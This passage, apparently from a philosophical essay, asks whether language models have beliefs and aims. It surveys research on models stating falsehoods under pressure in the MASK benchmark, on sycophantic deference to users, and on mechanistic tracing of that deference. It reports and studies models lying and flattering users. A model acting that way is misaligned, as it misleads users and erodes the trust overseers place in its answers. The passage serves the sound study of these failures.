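Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world by the standards of several leading theories of representation, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. On one view they consider, interpretationism, a system can't have one without the other. It desires what its actions tend to bring about, and it believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Models that write software over many steps seem to fit this description. But users set the models' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and a small change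 to a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and aims. Or the model may have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its statements may vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

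Millière and Buckner describe the default sceptical position, that attributing beliefs to a language model is a category error that comes from treating machines as human. This resembles Bennett and Hacker's objection, but it applies to the whole system instead of a part. Other critics question the measurements. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers trained to read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements, so they had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth.

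At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever argue that models literally answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, so the everyday word "answer" may not imply beliefs or intentions.

### Four kinds of purpose

Whether purposes affect a model's answers is easier to test than whether it has beliefs, provided that one says which purpose is meant.

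| Purpose | How it affects an answer | Can it differ between two answers from the same weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Only through the weights | No |
| Assistant character | Through the weights, when the prompt brings it out | Yes, if a prompt brings out another character |
| User's instruction | Through the prompt | Yes |
| Goal of a task in progress | Through the prompt and the text the model has written so far | Yes |

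The training objective is the easiest to misuse. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that its initial training rewarded it for predicting them. The objective helps explain why the model has the weights it has, but not why the same model gives two different answers.

Later training produces the helpful assistant that users normally meet. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes the view that a language model constantly selects the character that best fits the context. On this view, the assistant is one character among many, and a prompt can replace it with another.

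A user's instruction can differ from the goal of a task. For example, a user may ask for a press statement without mentioning a particular fact, but the statement may serve its purpose better if it gets that fact wrong.

### Asked neutrally and under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models in situations of this kind. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a task with an incentive to misstate the fact. Separately, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and it contradicts them, but not if it is evasive.

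Of the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%), while GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before. Models trained with more computation got more facts right when asked neutrally but were not more honest under pressure.

Since a model gives consistent answers when asked neutrally, a missing fact can't explain why it says something else under pressure. After removing the pressure, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched their classification in 83.6% of the clear cases, so the information needed to recognise the false statement was usually still available.

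*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six kinds of pressure prompt supplies the relevant facts, so those examples don't test recall from the weights. Calling a response a "lie" also goes beyond what the comparison establishes, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check whether the models had it.

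An instruction can partly counteract the pressure. When Ren and colleagues told the models to be honest and truthful, honesty rose by 12.2 points in Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points in Llama-2-13B. Changing the activations directly can have a larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one such method raised the share of honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2% on the same benchmark. Changing the activations can therefore make a model answer honestly more often while its weights stay fixed. But as with model editing, an intervention that produces honest answers may not act on the part of the model that normally determines whether it answers honestly.

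### When the user has an opinion

A model may also abandon a correct answer because the user believes something else, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. This is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a model may have the stable aim of pleasing the user.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this explanation on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and such a source supported different wrong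 answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. A model that aims to please the user should defer less when the user will never see its answer. They found little difference, although they had checked that the models understood the instructions about the audience. They conclude that sycophancy is mainly a failure to weigh information in the prompt properly.

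This is good evidence against a model having an aim that it pursues differently depending on who is watching. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training, because rewards for approval could have produced a fixed habit of deferring to users, whether or not they see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count, which might have suppressed approval-seeking.

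Deferring less to users is not always an improvement, because a model may also defer less to reliable sources. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as reliable, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Telling the models not to defer to the user tended to lower both rates. Such instructions can still help when the user is wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points with the user's mistaken belief still in the prompt.

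Shapira and colleagues also found weights that support this behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing them only for their role in sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general performance, including on tests of factual knowledge, changed little. The weights that determine how much a claim in the prompt affects the answer are therefore at least partly separate from those a model needs to recall facts.

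### From the user's opinion to the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced how a user's opinion moves through the network. Llama-3.1-8B answered their four-choice questions correctly until they added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied the vector at the final position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. The copied vector began to restore the right answer around layer 12. The model's answer isn't fixed until layer 17, so the opinion must reach the final position before the answer does.

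As a control, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two choices, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Copying the vector then had almost no effect before layer 17. They traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers. Switching off a few of them removed most of the agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, retrieved the user's answer when the user gave an opinion.

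In a multiple-choice question, "retrieving" an answer may only mean selecting one of the options in the prompt. But eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the model had to produce its own answer to a trivia question. When the user objects only by asking "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the original answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a model registers the user's mistake before agreeing with it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B never forms a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt contains the user's opinion. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the mistake. In twelve models, many of the attention heads that respond to isolated false statements also respond when a user states a false belief. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of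 sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

Both findings can be true, because a model may register that an answer is wrong without retrieving the right one. Pandey's experiment with Gemma shows that the error signal normally helps the model resist the user. The experiment is less informative about the 28% of cases in which the model agreed before anyone intervened. In those cases, the signal may have been overridden or too weak.

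### Playing Darwin

A prompt can also change a model's answers by giving it a role. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that these people would probably have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. When the prompt described the character in detail, the model identified itself as that person every time the researchers asked.

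Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the role also changed how the model represents facts, using a classifier trained to distinguish true from false statements by the model's activations. The role made the classifier rate false statements that the character would have believed as slightly less false than other false statements on the same topics, but the ratings stayed outside the range of true statements. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and Levinstein and Herrmann's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

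A behavioural test supports the same conclusion. The researchers made it look as if the model had already asserted one of the character's false beliefs, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended only 14.2% of these claims, and models that were only prompted defended fewer. The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. They often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

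Playing a role therefore seems to change the model's output more than what it represents as true. A user's stated opinion, however, seems to start affecting the model before it has reached an answer.

### Which questions need a purpose?

Suppose a model says that the Space Needle is in Seattle when asked neutrally, but in Portland when the user says they believe it is there. A stored link can explain why the neutral answer is Seattle rather than Paris. An explanation of the Portland answer must include the user's claim and how readily the model defers to such claims. If the model writes "Portland" in a press statement, the explanation must include the task. Explaining why one model defers more often than another requires looking at their training and the weights it produced.

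As with Mary's goals, a fuller account of the mechanism can include all these factors. An explanation that cites an instruction requires only that the prompt contain it and that the network respond to it. Attributing an aim to the model itself is a stronger claim, and it should predict something that the list of causes does not. For example, if a model wants to please the user, it should answer differently when the user isn't watching. Shapira and colleagues found little sign of this, so excessive reliance on the prompt better explains their results.

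The answers under pressure come closer to purposeful behaviour, because models misstated many different facts when a task gave them an incentive. But the incentive was in the prompt each time, so the aim belongs at least as much to whoever wrote the prompt. The case for a rememberer would be stronger if a model kept the same aim across unrelated conversations, without a prompt supplying it, and misstated facts only when that served the aim. The aim would still be part of the mechanism, but knowing it would let people predict which facts the model would misstate in untested situations.
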